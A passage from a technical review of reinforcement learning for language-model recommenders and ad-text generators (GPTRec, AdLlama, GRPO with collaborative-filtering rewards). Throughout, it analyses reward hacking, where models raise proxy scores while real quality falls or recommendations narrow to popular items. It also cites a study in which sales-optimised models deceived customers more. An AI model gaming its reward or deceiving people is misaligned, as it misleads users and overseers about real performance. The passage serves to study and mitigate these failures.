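*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes two forms of the problem in training on fixed sets of preferences. In one, a poor choice with few records looks good by chance, and the policy shifts towards it. In the other, training moves the policy away from a good choice that the initial model already favours, because that choice has few records. The paper proves that several preference methods suffer from both. The proofs don't cover exponential weighting, but both forms are caused by chance fluctuation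 where data are sparse, which is present in any recommendation log.

Evidence from recommenders is consistent with this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (ICML 2026) studied language models that learn to recommend from preference data. These models sometimes kept improving on their training objective while their recommendations stopped improving or got worse. The paper attributes this to training that focuses too much on a small set of comparisons. Its remedy, SIRIUS, adds signals that help the model distinguish relevant from irrelevant items, and it improved recommendations on several benchmarks. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) lists reliance on implicit rewards, such as the one in DPO's loss, as one of the core limitations of current generative recommenders.

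Exponential weighting doesn't compare chosen items with rejected ones, so it may avoid the fault that SIRIUS corrects. But removing the reward model doesn't guarantee that a better training score means better recommendations. It is safer to say that exponential weighting removes one route to reward hacking, probably the most dangerous one when most of the catalogue has no feedback.

### When PPO should do better

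Chidambaram and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings in which users interact with a small part of a large catalogue and give each item a numerical reward. They expect PPO and DPO to do better where the reward model generalises well enough to score most of the items a user hasn't tried, or where the feedback consists of comparisons that cover most of the catalogue. The first condition is easy to check in part by comparing the reward model with each item's average reward before training starts. Passing that check wouldn't be enough, because the errors that matter are on items outside the log.

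Netflix is still pursuing reinforcement learning. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GenPage*, describe a model of about 200 million parameters that generates a user's entire homepage, including the rows and the titles in them. They trained one version on observed feedback. The sign of each title's reward indicated whether showing it had been a success, and the size set the weight of the example. In a 14-day live test, this version raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%) over the existing system. The new model replaced several older ones at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to the training method.

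That version also has some protection against overrating obscure titles. During training, Wang and colleagues add randomly chosen titles as examples of failure. A rarely shown title appears far more often among the failures than among the successes, so the model learns to score it low unless there is good evidence for it. The drawback is a mild preference for popular titles.

Wang and colleagues trained another version against a learned reward model with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They had trained the reward model on pages produced by the existing system, so they expect it to be most reliable on similar pages, and they use a KL penalty to keep the policy's output close to those pages. The proxy score rose steadily during training, but they call this kind of evaluation "largely circular" because it scores the policy with the same reward model used to train it. By June 2026 they had not tested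 this version on live users, but they still regarded reinforcement learning as the most promising way to optimise a whole page.

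## PPO with a computed metric and with a click model: GPTRec and Facebook ad text

PPO ruined the recommenders that Chidambaram and colleagues trained on film and book ratings, and either the reward model or PPO itself could have been the cause. Two other projects used PPO with different kinds of reward, and it worked in both. The recommender GPTRec gets its reward from a formula computed from the log, so there is no reward model to exploit. AdLlama, a language model that writes Facebook ads, does use a learned reward model, but that model scores text and was trained on millions of comparisons. AdLlama's developers still had to choose carefully when to stop training.

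### How GPTRec builds a list

Most recommenders score every item separately and show the ones with the highest scores. If a user likes one space film, similar films all score highly and can fill the list. In *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, Petrov and Macdonald (2024) trained GPTRec, a recommender that chooses items one at a time and represents each as a single token rather than a sequence of codes. At each step, it takes the user's history and the items already on the list as input, gives every item in the catalogue a probability of coming next, and adds the most probable one. It can therefore leave out a fifth space film because the list already has four.

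Ordinary next-item training doesn't prepare a model to build a list one item at a time. Petrov and Macdonald tested SASRec, a widely used recommender, and found that its NDCG@10 was 33.7% lower when it built lists this way than when it ranked items by score. The logs also contain no ideal lists to learn from. GPTRec therefore first learned, through supervised training, to copy the lists of an existing recommender, the "teacher".

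For the film dataset, the teacher was a Markov chain, which takes seconds to train. It scores an item by how often that item followed each of the user's past choices, with less weight on older choices. Copying the Markov chain gave poor results on the games dataset, so Petrov and Macdonald used BERT4Rec, a strong transformer-based recommender, as the teacher there. After this stage, GPTRec was about as accurate as BERT4Rec on both datasets.

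### A reward without a reward model

In the second stage, PPO trained GPTRec on a reward that arrives item by item. For the item at position i, it is

reward = y / log₂(i + 1) + λ × (secondary term)

Here y is 1 if the item matches the user's logged choice and 0 otherwise, so the first terms add up to NDCG@10 over ten positions. λ sets the weight of the secondary term, which represents a second goal. For diversity, this term is the sum of the genre distances between the item and those ranked above it, divided by 90. For reducing popularity bias, it is the negative of the item's frequency in the training data.

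The value model is a second copy of the supervised GPTRec with a new output layer, trained to predict the remaining reward. The loss includes clipping but no KL penalty.

Petrov and Macdonald used MovieLens 1M, in a version with 3,416 films, and a dataset from the games shop Steam, with 201,963 users and only the 1,000 most popular games. These are the results on MovieLens:

| | NDCG@10 | Diversity | Popularity bias |
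| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT4Rec | 0.162 | 0.275 | 0.322 |
| GPTRec, supervised stage only | 0.164 | 0.280 | 0.447 |
| PPO for accuracy only | 0.168 | 0.288 | 0.421 |
| PPO with diversity, λ = 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.362 | 0.521 |
| PPO with diversity, λ = 1 | 0.127 | 0.435 | 0.502 |
| PPO against popularity, λ = 3 | 0.167 | 0.277 | 0.394 |
| PPO against popularity, λ = 6 | 0.139 | 0.265 | 0.174 |

Diversity can't exceed 0.5 on this scale, and a popularity bias of 1 means recommending the most popular films to everyone.

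When PPO optimised only for accuracy, NDCG@10 rose by 2.6% on MovieLens and 0.4% on Steam, and neither increase was statistically significant. Petrov and Macdonald conclude that the supervised stage is enough if accuracy is all that matters.

When the reward also included diversity, PPO traded accuracy for it according to the weights in the reward formula. At λ = 1, NDCG@10 was 0.041 lower than with the accuracy-only reward and diversity was 0.147 higher, so the total reward was 0.106 higher. Most of the lost accuracy came from the lower places on the list. The first item earns no diversity reward because it has nothing above it to differ from, and the hidden film came first almost as often as with the accuracy-only reward (8.0% of cases, down from 8.3%). It appeared in the top ten in 17.5% of cases, down from 27.9%.

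The usual way to get a diverse list is to re-rank the output of an accurate recommender. Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR), for example, picks items one by one, weighing each item's score against its similarity to those already picked. Petrov and Macdonald compared GPTRec with BERT4Rec plus re-ranking across a range of weights. GPTRec had the better trade-off in three cases out of four, and there was no clear difference in the fourth, popularity bias on Steam. At equal diversity on Steam, GPTRec's NDCG@10 was 10% higher than with MMR. On MovieLens, it reached an NDCG@10 of 0.139 with a popularity bias of 0.174, compared with 0.127 and 0.189 for re-ranking.

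### Cost and stability

At first, training one model took up to a week because GPTRec generates items one at a time, which left the GPU idle much of the time. Petrov and Macdonald cut this to a few hours by moving generation to separate CPU processes, which saved recent lists in a cache for the GPU to train on. Some cached lists come from slightly older versions of the policy, which PPO's probability ratio accounts for. The finished model takes about 300 milliseconds to recommend a list because it runs once for each position.

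Petrov and Macdonald report no collapse in 64,000 training steps. However, they chose the final checkpoint by its score on validation data, so readers can't tell from the published results whether later checkpoints were worse. The validation set also had only 128 users, and the hidden film was in the top ten for about 28% of them, so each score depends on roughly 36 hits.

### How far this clears PPO

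On MovieLens 1M, PPO with a learned reward model cut NDCG@10 by 77%, while PPO with a computed reward raised it slightly. Even with the heaviest diversity weight, NDCG@10 fell only 22% relative to the supervised model. PPO therefore doesn't necessarily cause a severe loss of accuracy in a recommender, even without a KL penalty.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion-Based Recommender Systems via Reinforcement Learning with Reward Function Optimization* (2025) also supports this. It compared ways to train recommenders that refine random noise into predictions of what a user will like. On MovieLens 1M and two other datasets, PPO did about as well as REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, and better than the usual supervised loss.

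GPTRec is an imperfect control for the Netflix study, though. Its reward is also its test metric, so PPO kept reinforcing next-item prediction, which the reward in the Netflix study didn't do. The models and settings also differed. We therefore can't tell from GPTRec's success whether overrated items or forgetting caused the collapse in the Netflix study. The computed reward does make failure easier to detect, because a validation score doesn't contain a reward model's errors.

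### What an exact reward leaves out

GPTRec's accuracy reward has the same flaws as NDCG. It gives full credit for recommending a film that the user chose and then disliked, and none for one that they would have loved but didn't choose.

Chen and colleagues prove that rewarding matches with the logged item is harmless in principle. Let p(i) be the true probability that a user chooses item i next. If a match earns a reward of 1, the expected reward for recommending item i is p(i), and the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(i) exp(p(i) / β), where π₀ is the initial policy and β is the weight of the penalty. This policy reverses the initial order of two items only if the one that moves up has the higher p. Every item that enters the top K therefore has a higher p than every item that leaves, so the expected hit rate can't fall at any K.

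In their GRPO experiments it did fall, deep in the list. Real training uses one logged choice instead of p, updates only the items it samples, and shares one network across all users. To trace the drop, Chen and colleagues calculated before training the total advantage each item would receive across all users. In 45% of the test cases on office products, the correct item had a negative total because it often came up as a wrong answer for other users. Where the total was most negative, the hit rate in the top 500 fell by 23.4 points.

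Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the relative scores of 16 items outside each sampled group. With this penalty, the loss in those cases was only 3.1 points. Overall, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost under GRPO on office products and kept the gain at the top of the list.

An exact reward is also sparse. At the start of Chen and colleagues' training, the logged item was among the 16 samples for about 40% of histories in the two smallest catalogues and for 11% to 24% in the other three. When the logged item is missing, every sample scores zero and GRPO gets no training signal from that history. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026) attributes a failed attempt to improve a generative recommender with GRPO to this problem. It tested one reward for finding the right post and another that also gave credit for ranking it higher. Both left HR@10 2.4% below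 the supervised model, with results identical to four decimal places. PPO's value model provides some signal even when a list misses, because the zero reward is lower than it predicted, but that signal doesn't indicate which item would have been right.

A learned reward avoids the sparsity by giving every item a score, but the scores may be wrong. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* compares the two kinds of reward on Amazon products. Rewards based on text similarity or on another recommender's predictions kept rising even when accuracy fell. A simple reward for matching the logged item worked better, and adding ranking information to it raised NDCG by 3% to 4%.

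A computed reward also protects only what its formula includes. When Petrov and Macdonald rewarded diversity on MovieLens, popularity bias rose from 0.42 to about 0.5 because the formula for those runs had no popularity term. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), which uses a method related to best-of-n instead of PPO, found that optimising diversity or fairness alone could quickly reduce accuracy, so its reward also includes NDCG, as GPTRec's does.

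### From click-through rates to a reward model

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advertiser's ad text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions at once. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind this tool to write text that more people click on. This task differs from recommending items because the model writes the text and Facebook's delivery system decides who sees it.

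Jiang and colleagues trained the reward model on ads that people had written before the tool existed. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, as better. They kept only texts with at least 2,000 views, which gave about 7 million pairs, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to them. A model that predicted the click-through rate itself was worse at telling similar texts apart.

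On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 69.6% for InstructGPT's reward model on new labellers. Much of the error may come from noise in the labels. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the worse text will come out ahead by chance about 36% of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore agree with the label in only about 64% of such pairs.

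The two texts in a pair may also have reached different audiences. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, 2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms and found that the delivery system showed different versions of an ad to different kinds of people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap in clicks within each pair to the text. If delivery was uneven in their data too, part of that gap comes from differences in who saw each version.

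### Training AdLlama with PPO

Jiang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to imitate good rewrites, some by contractors and some by a larger model. They then ran PPO with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy. They added a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The paper doesn't give the strength of either penalty.

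The reward model's score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation. They chose an earlier checkpoint by monitoring the scores of a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and having people compare a small number of ads. The human comparisons were important because the two reward models could share errors, as members of an ensemble can.

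### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the supervised model AdLlama was trained from. For each advertiser, Jiang and colleagues counted clicks and views on all the ads created in that period that were meant to prompt an immediate response, such as a click or purchase.

AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13.2%, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of about 13%.

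Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, although not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions better. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, and more versions give it more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of texts rather than their quality.

The test also can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of the click data, because the supervised model was trained without click-through rates. Supervised training that gave more weight to the most-clicked ads, similar to the method that worked best for Chidambaram and colleagues, might have done as well.

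### Why a weak reward was good enough for ads

AdLlama's reward model was barely better than guessing on individual pairs, but PPO still trained a useful model with it. As in the four-film example, a reward model's average accuracy matters less than its errors on the outputs the policy moves towards.

GPTRec doesn't have this problem, because its formula gives a correct value for every possible list. Possible ads far outnumber the items in any catalogue, and 7 million pairs cover almost none of them, but a new ad consists of familiar words and phrases. If asking a question tends to attract clicks, the reward model can learn this from thousands of ads and apply it to one it has never seen, even though luck decides many individual comparisons. AdLlama also rewrites the same kind of ads as those in the reward model's training data, and the KL penalty helps keep its output close to ordinary ad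 text.

Chidambaram and colleagues' recommenders didn't have this help, because they used no information about an item's content. For a book with two ratings, the reward model has almost nothing to generalise from. Item descriptions might help, but they still don't show whether a particular person will enjoy a book.

People also check ads before anyone sees them. A repetitive or irrelevant draft does little harm if the advertiser rejects it, whereas a recommender usually shows its choices directly to users, who can't tell what it left out. This safeguard depends on how the tool works. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) quotes an agency employee who complained that Meta applies many of its newer AI enhancements unless advertisers opt out. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers alone have been responsible for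 what these tools do to their ads since 30 October 2026. Both reports concern Meta's AI advertising tools in general, not AdLlama specifically.

### What clicks fail to capture

Advertisers mostly want customers, and a click is only a step towards gaining one. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to optimise for purchases, but these are so rare that the data would have been much noisier. They also note that their reward does not account for creativity, the tone an advertiser asks for, or the variety of ads across the platform.

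The live test measured clicks too, so it couldn't detect text that attracts clicks without attracting customers, or that misleads people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that when language models were optimised to sell products to simulated customers, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Nobody has reported such an effect for AdLlama, but its published results include no measure of ad accuracy or of what people did after they clicked.

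## Collaborative-filtering scores as reward: recommendations narrow to fewer items

A reward for matching the logged item, such as GPTRec's, gives every other item zero. Some developers have therefore tried to score those other items with collaborative filtering, an older kind of recommender. It predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people, without using item descriptions. If someone bought a razor, and other customers who bought it often went on to buy a certain shaving cream, the cream gets a high score for that person.

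Collaborative-filtering scores are appealing as a reward because every item in the catalogue has one, they depend on the user, and they require no new labels. Four recent papers trained language models on such scores, all with GRPO, the PPO variant without a value model. Accuracy got worse in two of them, and a third found that recommendations can narrow to far fewer items even when accuracy hardly changes.

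### Two early warnings

Both warnings date from October 2025. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* describes ReRe, a language model with half a billion parameters that recommends by writing the title of the next item. The paper compares several rewards on two sets of Amazon reviews, one for industrial products and one for toys. The collaborative reward was the raw score that the recommender SASRec gave to each generated item.

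| Reward | Industrial: HR@10 | Industrial: NDCG@10 | Toys: HR@10 | Toys: NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec's score | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0437 | 0.0197 |
| Text similarity to the logged item | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0556 | 0.0307 |
| Exact match | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
| Exact match plus ranking penalty | 0.1707 | 0.1256 | 0.1125 | 0.0762 |
| *SASRec itself, for comparison* | 0.1088 | 0.0806 | 0.0581 | 0.0374 |

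Accuracy fell while the collaborative reward kept rising. The final policy was less accurate than SASRec, so training did not transfer much of the information in the scores to the policy.

This was a harsh test of the reward. The figures in the fourth row match those of a version that skipped supervised training on purchase histories, so the other runs probably skipped it too. If so, the model had to learn the whole task from the collaborative reward. ReRe also updates the KL penalty's reference policy during training, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to a fixed starting point.

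The reward chosen for ReRe gives 1 point for the logged item and divides a 1-point penalty among the wrong items in the group. A wrong item that the policy ranked at position ρ gets a share proportional to 1 / log(ρ + 1), so the wrong item ranked most likely gets the largest penalty. If the policy generates four items and the second-ranked one is correct, the rewards in rank order are −0.52, 1, −0.26 and −0.22.

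Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, used the same reward for an open-source recommender that generates semantic IDs. With this reward, HR@10 was 0.1586 on industrial products and 0.1634 on office products, compared with 0.1088 and 0.1120 for SASRec. When they replaced the ranking penalty with SASRec's scores, accuracy dropped significantly, though they show the size of the drop only in a chart, without figures. They suspect reward hacking, because the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

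The two papers share several authors and much of their method, so they aren't independent confirmations. Neither paper tested which part of the collaborative score caused the problem.

### Fewer items at almost the same accuracy

*Echoes in Filter Bubble* (May 2026), a paper on popularity bias in generative recommenders, left the question of how this bias arises under reinforcement learning to future work. Later that year, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, reported experiments that address it.

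The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and two Amazon datasets, Beauty (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and Sports (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). They tested semantic IDs and, separately, atomic IDs, which give each item a single token of its own. After supervised training, the model went through 400 steps of GRPO with 16 candidate items per history. A frozen SASRec model scored the candidates.

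Li and colleagues measured accuracy and counted how many different items came first on at least one test user's list. They also ran two controls, one with random numbers as the reward and one with the exact-match reward and the ranking penalty. Each cell in the table gives HR@10, then the number of different items ranked first. The trained models' results are averages over three runs.

| | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
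| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before GRPO | 0.0851 / 1,317 | 0.0473 / 840 | 0.0899 / 857 | 0.0487 / 463 |
| Random reward | 0.0849 / 1,313 | 0.0476 / 840 | 0.0902 / 878 | 0.0485 / 459 |
| Exact match plus ranking | 0.0876 / 1,659 | 0.0495 / 788 | 0.0925 / 953 | 0.0501 / 406 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0843 / 837 | 0.0418 / 169 | 0.0888 / 544 | 0.0496 / 168 |

Training on SASRec's scores cut the number of distinct items ranked first by 36% to 80%. On Beauty with semantic IDs, HR@10 went from 0.0851 to 0.0843, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in any run, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the narrowing. On Sports with semantic IDs, HR@10 also fell by 12%, which made the damage easier to see.

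The controls matter because reinforcement learning can narrow a policy's outputs even when the reward has no fault. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how policies often settle on a few outputs when many would earn nearly the same reward. In the controls, random rewards left the number of first items almost unchanged, and the exact-match reward lowered it by at most 13%, even though the exact-match runs with semantic IDs used a learning rate more than three times as high. The narrowing therefore comes mainly from the collaborative scores.

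Although the overall hit rate was stable, Li and colleagues found that it fell for users whose hidden item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity in the catalogue. For these users, HR@10 fell by 9% on Beauty and 56% on Sports with semantic IDs, and by 28% and 47% with atomic IDs.

SASRec itself recommends a wide range of items, rather than the same few to everyone. When Li and colleagues used it to rank the catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports, more than the language model did before or after GRPO. Its rankings also fitted individual users, with an HR@10 of 0.0695 on Beauty, compared with 0.0130 when everyone was given the same list, ordered by average score.

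### An item's average and the personal remainder

Li and colleagues traced the narrowing to a part of the score that has nothing to do with the user. They split the score of item i for user u into two terms:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score across users, and ε(u, i) is how far this user's score lies above or below that average. Suppose a shop has three users and three products. The table gives each score, with the personal remainder in brackets:

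| | Shampoo | Beard oil | Nail polish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 8 (0) | 3 (−1) | 7 (+3) |
| User 2 | 7 (−1) | 6 (+2) | 1 (−3) |
| User 3 | 9 (+1) | 3 (−1) | 4 (0) |
| Item's average | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Shampoo has the highest raw score for all three users, but the item with the highest personal remainder is nail polish for the first user, beard oil for the second and shampoo for the third.

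GRPO subtracts the mean reward of one user's items, so it doesn't remove an item's average across users. The first user's three scores have a mean of 6, which puts shampoo 2 points above the mean and nail polish 1 point above. GRPO would raise the probability of shampoo the most, although this user likes it no more than anyone else does.

Collaborative filtering tends to produce average scores that differ widely between items. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analysed the predicted scores of three recommenders, arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. It used singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns, each made from one list of user weights and one list of item weights. In the strongest pattern, the item weights were almost proportional to the items' popularity,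 with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 would mean exactly proportional).

The models also over-recommended popular items. In a dataset from the Chinese review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions but over 99.7% of one standard model's recommendations. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the short vectors that represent users and items, because with fewer dimensions the popularity pattern takes up a larger share of the score.

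However, popularity only partly explains an item's average score. In Li and colleagues' data, the logarithm of an item's interaction count explained 38% of the variation in SASRec's average scores on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

To test the two parts separately, they trained one policy on the averages and another on the remainders. On Beauty with semantic IDs, the policy trained on averages put 32 different items first across 15,750 users, and its HR@10 fell to 0.0318. The policy trained on remainders put 1,830 different items first. On Sports, the counts were 15 for the averages policy and 699 for the remainders policy.

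Changing the weight of the average in the reward had a similarly regular effect. On Beauty with semantic IDs:

| Weight of the item's average | Distinct first items | HR@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 358 | 0.0737 |
| 1 (raw score) | 837 | 0.0843 |
| 0.75 | 1,075 | 0.0848 |
| 0.5 | 1,349 | 0.0850 |
| 0.25 | 1,624 | 0.0841 |
| 0 (remainder only) | 1,830 | 0.0813 |

The count rose with every reduction in weight, in this setting and in the other three. This is good evidence that the average contributes to the narrowing. Li and colleagues add that the separate runs don't measure how much of the original narrowing the average caused.

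### Why the policy became narrower than its scorer

If GRPO had fully maximised the reward, each user would have received the item SASRec scored highest for them. On Beauty, there would have been 3,407 distinct first items across users, more than twice as many as before training. The narrowing therefore happens during optimisation, before the reward is fully maximised.

One likely reason is that all users share one network. Raising the probability of an item with a high average score increases the reward for nearly everyone, so the updates from different users add up. The parts of the scores specific to each user push the network in different directions and take longer to learn. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary supervised training, where the popularity pattern grew first and fastest. Popularity bias was worst early in training and then eased, but it was still pronounced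 at the end.

GRPO might also recover with more training, but the published runs show no sign of this. Li and colleagues tried three learning rates with atomic IDs. As the learning rate rose, the number of first items fell from 776 to 544 to 482 on Beauty, and from 337 to 168 to 133 on Sports.

The choice of candidates probably also contributes. SASRec scores only the 16 items that the policy generates for a user, and the item it would score highest of all 7,819 will often be missing. If all 16 suit the user about equally well, the differences in their scores come mostly from the items' average scores.

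Even a policy that copied SASRec perfectly would have become more varied but less accurate. SASRec's HR@10 was 0.0695 on Beauty and 0.0381 on Sports, lower than the language model's before GRPO.

### Correcting the reward item by item

The first correction that Li and colleagues propose is per-item centering, which subtracts each item's average score from every score it receives and trains on the remainder. To get these averages, SASRec scores the whole catalogue for 4,000 randomly chosen purchase histories before GRPO starts. Using only 500 histories gave almost the same result (1,823 distinct first items instead of 1,830).

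Centred scores can still differ in spread. If one item's scores vary across users with a standard deviation of 3 and another's with a standard deviation of 1, a user who likes both unusually well, by one standard deviation, gives the first a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 1. Per-item standardisation removes this difference:

reward = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(s(i), s₀)

Here s(i) is the standard deviation of the item's scores across the sampled histories. The floor s₀ keeps the division from magnifying tiny differences for items whose scores hardly vary. In the main experiments, s₀ was the 10th percentile of s across the catalogue.

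The next table compares these corrections with three alternatives. Again, each cell gives HR@10 and the number of distinct first items.

| | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.0843 / 837 | 0.0418 / 169 | 0.0888 / 544 | 0.0496 / 168 |
| Standardised per user | 0.0821 / 699 | 0.0414 / 205 | 0.0884 / 524 | 0.0492 / 172 |
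| Ten times the KL coefficient | 0.0843 / 847 | 0.0426 / 192 | 0.0887 / 543 | 0.0497 / 169 |
| Popularity penalty | 0.0852 / 1,377 | 0.0447 / 349 | 0.0902 / 729 | 0.0504 / 214 |
| Centred per item | 0.0813 / 1,830 | 0.0433 / 699 | 0.0904 / 829 | 0.0506 / 266 |
| Standardised per item | 0.0818 / 1,915 | 0.0464 / 1,652 | 0.0903 / 874 | 0.0513 / 366 |

Standardising scores per item produced the largest number of distinct first items in every setting, 1.6 to 9.8 times as many as the raw score. Centering came second. A few items account for much of the problem, since correcting only the 1% of items with the highest averages (79 items on Beauty) achieved 27% to 44% of the gain from centering all items.

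Standardising scores per user had little effect when Li and colleagues tested it alone. The method comes from *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which compares an item's score with the same user's scores for other items, divides by their standard deviation and limits the result to between −3 and 3. GRPO already standardises the rewards for each user, so it cancels this rescaling, and only the limit can have an effect. Hu and colleagues combine the rescaled score with several other rewards, including one for exact matches. They report accuracy but not the range of items recommended, so it isn't known whether their recommender narrows to fewer items.

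On Beauty with semantic IDs, centering lowered HR@10 from 0.0843 to 0.0813, a statistically significant drop in all three runs. Standardisation lowered it to 0.0818, which wasn't clearly different from the result with the raw score but was significantly below the model's accuracy before GRPO. Accuracy fell for users whose hidden item was among the most popular. For users whose hidden item was moderately popular, standardisation raised HR@10 to 0.0401, from 0.0315 with the raw score and 0.0346 before GRPO.

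In the other three settings, both corrections gave higher accuracy than the raw score. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other collaborative-filtering models. The raw scores narrowed the recommendations in every combination of model, dataset and identifier, and both corrections always broadened them again. The accuracy gain, however, depends on the scorer. With one of these models, on Sports with semantic IDs, standardisation raised the number of first items from 412 to 3,079, but HR@10 fell from 0.0475 to 0.0392.

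Removing half of the average may be a better compromise. On Beauty with semantic IDs, this kept HR@10 at 0.0850, and the number of distinct first items was slightly higher than before GRPO. On Sports with semantic IDs, it was more accurate than removing the average entirely, but gave only 364 distinct first items.

The exact-match reward with its ranking penalty was more accurate than either corrected collaborative reward in three of the four settings, and with atomic IDs it also produced a larger number of distinct first items. Standardised collaborative scores had a clear advantage only in variety with semantic IDs. Li and colleagues report no run that combines the exact-match and collaborative rewards, which would be a natural next test.

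A larger number of first items isn't a benefit in itself, since random recommendations would also produce very many. Li and colleagues didn't test on live users, so their results don't show whether people would prefer the broader recommendations. They do show that the raw reward reduced variety without making the recommendations more accurate in most settings.

### Why a stronger KL penalty barely helped

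The usual defence against a faulty reward is to keep the policy closer to its starting point. Li and colleagues did this by raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, and the number of distinct first items changed by at most about 23 in any setting.

Part of the explanation is that a penalty coefficient of 0.01 is still very low. In one run on Beauty, with atomic IDs and a tenth of the usual learning rate, the policy ended up 0.47 nats from its starting point. Even at the higher coefficient, the penalty for that distance would be only about 0.005, whereas GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1. The tenfold increase wasn't enough, but a much stronger penalty might have worked.

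A more basic problem is that recommendations can narrow a great deal while every user's policy stays close to the original. Suppose the initial policy gives a user's favourite niche product a probability of 35%, a bestseller 30% and all other items combined 35%. Training changes these to 30%, 40% and 30%. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the bestseller now ranks first. If the same shift happens for thousands of users with different niche favourites, they all get the same first item instead of thousands of different ones. The KL penalty averages each user's distance from the initial policy and has no term for whether different users get the same items.

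The penalty is much better suited to preventing a shift towards obscure items than one towards bestsellers, because obscure items start out so improbable. Bestsellers are already likely to be recommended, so a small advantage in reward is enough to make them more probable than competing items.

Generative recommenders favour popular items even before reinforcement learning. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) found that they amplify popularity bias with each code they generate, and more strongly for later codes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues on Beauty with semantic IDs, the average user's first item was at the 84th percentile of SASRec's item averages before GRPO and at the 90th after. The items that lost their first places were also fairly popular. Their median popularity was at the 81st percentile, compared with the 90th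 for items that kept their first places.

A strong enough KL penalty would preserve the initial policy's variety by preventing most change, but it would also preserve that policy's preference for popular items. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves that the penalty preserves some diversity in language models that search for paths through a network. This helped if the initial model was already capable, but the penalty reduced accuracy on the training task. Centering avoids this trade-off because it changes which items the policy moves towards, and it worked at the original coefficient of 0.001.

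### Penalising uncertain items also favours popular ones

Another common defence is pessimism, which lowers an item's predicted reward when the prediction is uncertain. The variance penalty for ensembles of reward models does this. In a recommender, the uncertain predictions are mostly for items with little feedback, so the penalty pushes the policy towards popular items.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, using data from the video app Kuaishou. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) They trained an ensemble of reward models on logged feedback and used it to train a policy with an actor-critic method, which is simpler than PPO but also has a policy and a value model. As they increased the penalty for uncertainty, the policy's reward per video rose, but a growing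 share of its recommendations came from the categories that dominated the training data.

The policies were tested on simulated users built from the nearly complete KuaiRec data. A simulated user left when a category repeated within a few videos, or after 30 videos at most. The reward was the share of each video's length that the user watched.

| | No penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Uncertainty and entropy terms |
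| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward per video | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Videos per session | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| Total reward per session | 12.0 | 11.4 | 20.5 |
| Share from dominant categories | 36% | 48% | 38% |

With the uncertainty penalty, people watched more of each recommended video, as intended, but sessions became shorter and the total reward fell slightly.

The last column is their proposed fix, called DORL. It changes the predicted reward r̂ to

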